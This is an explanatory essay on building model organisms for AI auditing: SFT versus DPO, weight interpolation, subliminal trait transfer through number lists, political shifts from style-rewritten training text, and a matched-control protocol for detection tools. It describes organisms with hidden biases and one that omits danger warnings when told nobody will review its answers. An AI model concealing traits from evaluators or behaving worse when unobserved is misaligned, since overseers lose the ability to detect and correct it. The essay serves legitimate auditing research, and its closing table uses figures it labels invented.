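*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) proposes checking that a model organism shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and has reasoning and activations like the base model's except where the behaviour is involved.

The reasoning test used only GSM8K problems that both models had solved, so that the judge model couldn't identify the organism by its wrong answers. The judge saw a few labelled examples of each model's reasoning and then guessed which model had written new ones. Accuracy near 50 percent means the judge can't tell the models apart. Higher accuracy shows that training changed how the organism reasons on unrelated problems, but it doesn't show what changed.

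They first retested 80 published organisms that followed hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. SFT had reduced their reasoning score to 46.7 percent of the base model's, where 100 percent means indistinguishable. Retraining them with DPO significantly improved their reasoning, chat quality and general knowledge. The original SFT targets were single "yes" or "no" tokens, so another model's prose can't have caused the change in reasoning, which means narrow training can make an organism unnatural by itself.

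DPO uses a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. With $p_0$ for the model before training, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The bracket measures how much more the surprisal of the preferred answer has fallen than that of the rejected one. This is the same kind of subtraction as comparing teacher text with control text, with the rejected answer as the control. If one model wrote both answers in the same style, the style does little to distinguish them, so training has less reason to reinforce it. If different models wrote them, style may be the easiest difference to learn.

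Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to show three biases in medical questions, such as choosing a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. GPT-5.2 wrote the training questions, but the model was trained only on the choice of answer. Any reasoning it wrote in the tests therefore came from how the model already wrote, not from imitating GPT-5.2's explanations. DPO again did better than SFT, with medical accuracy scores 0.10 to 0.17 higher on a scale where 1 is the base model's level. Because the targets contained no prose, this advantage can't come from cancelling a writer's style. It may come from DPO changing the model less.

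When the researchers mixed in general chat data, the organisms did pick up other writers' style, which made their reasoning easier to tell from the base model's in all six comparisons. One chat collection used a lot of markdown. After training on it, 11.1 percent of the organisms' reasoning traces contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the base model. Another collection had terser prose, and organisms trained on it wrote about half as many lines. Chat data may weaken the signs of a narrow topic, but it can replace them with signs of its own style.

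The most natural organisms came from moving a DPO-trained model's weights part of the way back to the base model's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}.$$

For one age bias, the rate of biased answers stayed about the same at $q = 0.8$ but fell below the researchers' minimum at 0.6 or lower. This can reduce side effects without any new training text.

More natural organisms weren't always harder to audit. One inspection tool extracted more information about a racial bias from organisms with better medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias from organisms with better chat quality. Wang and colleagues describe these relationships as correlational. A tool's result on one organism therefore doesn't show how well it works in general.

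### Subliminal learning

In the owl experiment, a teacher model passed a trait to a student model through lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love owls, and the student was a new copy of the same model, trained on 10,000 of the lists. GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction generated a control set. Neither the researchers nor the models they asked could reliably find the trait in the lists.

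The researchers who discovered the effect also proved a result that helps explain it. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and one small training step on a loss $L$ moves the teacher's parameters by $a$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs on number prompts when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Ja$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to match them, its parameters move by

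$$b = \eta J^{\top}Ja, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a\cdot b = \eta\lVert Ja\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change. Since $a$ points in a direction that lowers $L$, the student's step can't raise $L$, apart from effects that are negligible when the step is small. If $L$ measured surprisal on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl", training on numbers could make that sentence more probable.

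Suppose a model has two parameters. The first controls its fondness for owls, and its number lists depend on the sum of both. Training the teacher to like owls raises the first parameter by 0.1, which also changes its lists. A student from the same base model, trained to match those lists, would raise both parameters by 0.05 and gain half of the teacher's added fondness for owls. With a different base model, the same change in the lists could involve parameters that have nothing to do with owls. The proof assumes that the student matches the teacher's output values directly, but the experiments used sampled and filtered text, so the proof doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

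*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences transfer between OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, Qwen named dogs in 10.1 percent of answers before training on number lists from an OLMo model that preferred dogs, and in 5.2 percent afterward. This supports the Lottery researchers' choice of different architectures, at least for number lists. It doesn't rule out all transfer between families, since models from other families have called themselves Claude after training on Claude's ordinary text.

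The effect can also be fragile within one model family. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of LoRA, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. With a teacher that favoured wolves, a Qwen student named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training, and in 20.8 percent after training at rank 8, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. At rank 32, the rate fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the system prompt used in training. The paper's title may be too broad, because the original study found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

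The student's perplexity on the number lists will fall, but mostly because it learns the format. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trait depended on a small set of tokens where teacher and student made different predictions. If 2 percent of tokens carried the trait, and their surprisal fell by 0.5 nats more than in a control student, average surprisal would differ by only 0.01 nats per token. An evaluator could detect this difference with enough lists, but couldn't tell from it that the trait was about owls.

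Scoring "owl" as an answer to a question about favourite animals would show the change clearly, but the evaluator has to think of testing for owls. Scoring many animals is better, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often raises related traits too. The evaluator should also ask for the least favourite animal, in case the model has only become more likely to write "owl". When the trait is unknown, comparing activations may help. Minder and colleagues' agent identified a Qwen model's preference for cats without sending it any prompts, although the model's training text contained only numbers.

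### Evolution in the style of Trump's tweets

Fine-tuning a model on text in a visible style can also give it traits that the text never mentions. Anders Cairns Woodruff had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rewritten text and ran it ten times through the Political Compass test, a questionnaire about economic and social views. Its answers became significantly more authoritarian. The shift was smaller but still present when half of the training text was in Wallace's own words.

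One plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 already associated the style with a person and that person's views, since people's politics can show in how they write. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* cites studies in which researchers inferred ideology from non-political social media posts. But other kinds of narrow training can also change political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from coastal areas and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved away from the base model's views, but their answers were usually similar to each other.

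An experimenter could test whether Trump's style in particular caused the shift by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same excerpts in equally blunt styles that suggest different politics or none. Students trained on these versions should then differ in the directions those styles suggest. An unrelated student model would also help, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share hidden patterns.

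In this case, perplexity would easily show the borrowed style. The student's surprisal on new Trump-like text would fall, even if the text were about beetles. But that drop wouldn't reveal the change in political answers, and low perplexity on Trump's authoritarian statements could come from their wording alone. The evaluator should score pairs of opposing answers in the same plain wording, such as "I agree" and "I disagree", before and after training. Ordinary ability tests could also miss the change. In experiments on other harmless-looking training data, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports shifts in views on unrelated subjects while accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 1 percentage point.

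### A protocol with a matched control

A matched control is a model trained in the same way as the organism, on answers by the same writer to the same prompts, but without the target behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five such pairs from Qwen3-8B. One organism failed to warn users of clear dangers when the system prompt said that nobody would review its answers. Its control always gave the warning. Under ten kinds of prompting attack, organisms and controls showed the bad behaviours at indistinguishable rates. Without the controls, a researcher might have counted some of the organisms' bad answers as successful detections.

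Kane and colleagues then briefly trained both models in each pair on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only 5 percent of the parameters. The organisms learned the behaviour faster than their controls. To use this method, you have to guess which behaviour to test for, but not what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

When another model writes the training text, the experimenter can proceed as follows.

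1. **Write both sets of answers with the same model.** Use the same prompts, temperature and length limit. Ask for the target behaviour in one set and for ordinary answers in the other, with otherwise identical instructions. For DPO, have the same model write the preferred and rejected answers.
2. **Compare the two sets before training.** Check their length, formatting and average surprisal under the untuned model, and read the most surprising tokens. If the instruction to flatter users also makes the writer more cheerful everywhere, have it rewrite the ordinary answers in that tone.
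3. **Train an organism and a control with identical settings**, using several random seeds. Train another pair on versions that the untuned model has rewritten in its own words. If a result disappears in the second pair, it probably depended on the writer's style, provided the behaviour is still just as frequent.
4. **Measure the behaviour on prompts that should trigger it and on prompts that shouldn't.** When comparing training methods, match these rates first. Use new system prompts and layouts as well, because *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that a model can tie a behaviour to a phrase or format repeated in its training data.
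5. **Score two kinds of new text under the untuned model, the organism and the control.** The first is the writer's ordinary answers, which measure borrowed style. The second is pairs of answers in plain wording that differ only in the behaviour.
6. **Test general abilities and reasoning.** Off-model text can lower reasoning performance by itself, as *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports, so compare the organism with the control as well as with the untuned model.
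7. **Run each detection tool on both trained models** without telling the investigator which is which. Count how often it reports the behaviour in the control. If the tool needs a reference model, try the control as well as the untuned model.

Suppose Claude writes the training text for a model organism that favours Italian food. The invented figures below show how much average surprisal changes relative to the untuned model, in nats per token.

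| New text | Organism | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary answers | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| Plain recommendations of Italian dishes | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| Plain recommendations of other dishes | −0.10 | −0.16 |

Both models picked up Claude's style to about the same extent, so the first row isn't evidence of a food preference. Surprisal fell by 0.50 more in the organism than in the control on the Italian recommendations, but by 0.06 less on the other dishes. That difference is good evidence that the organism has the intended preference. A detection tool that reported "long, polite answers with headings" for both models would have found Claude's style.

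Comparing a model with its matched control won't reveal traits that the writer passes on in all its answers. If training on Claude's text makes both models call themselves Claude, for example, the comparison will show no difference. Comparing each with the untuned model will show the change, and a second control trained on another writer's answers can help show whether the change came from Claude.
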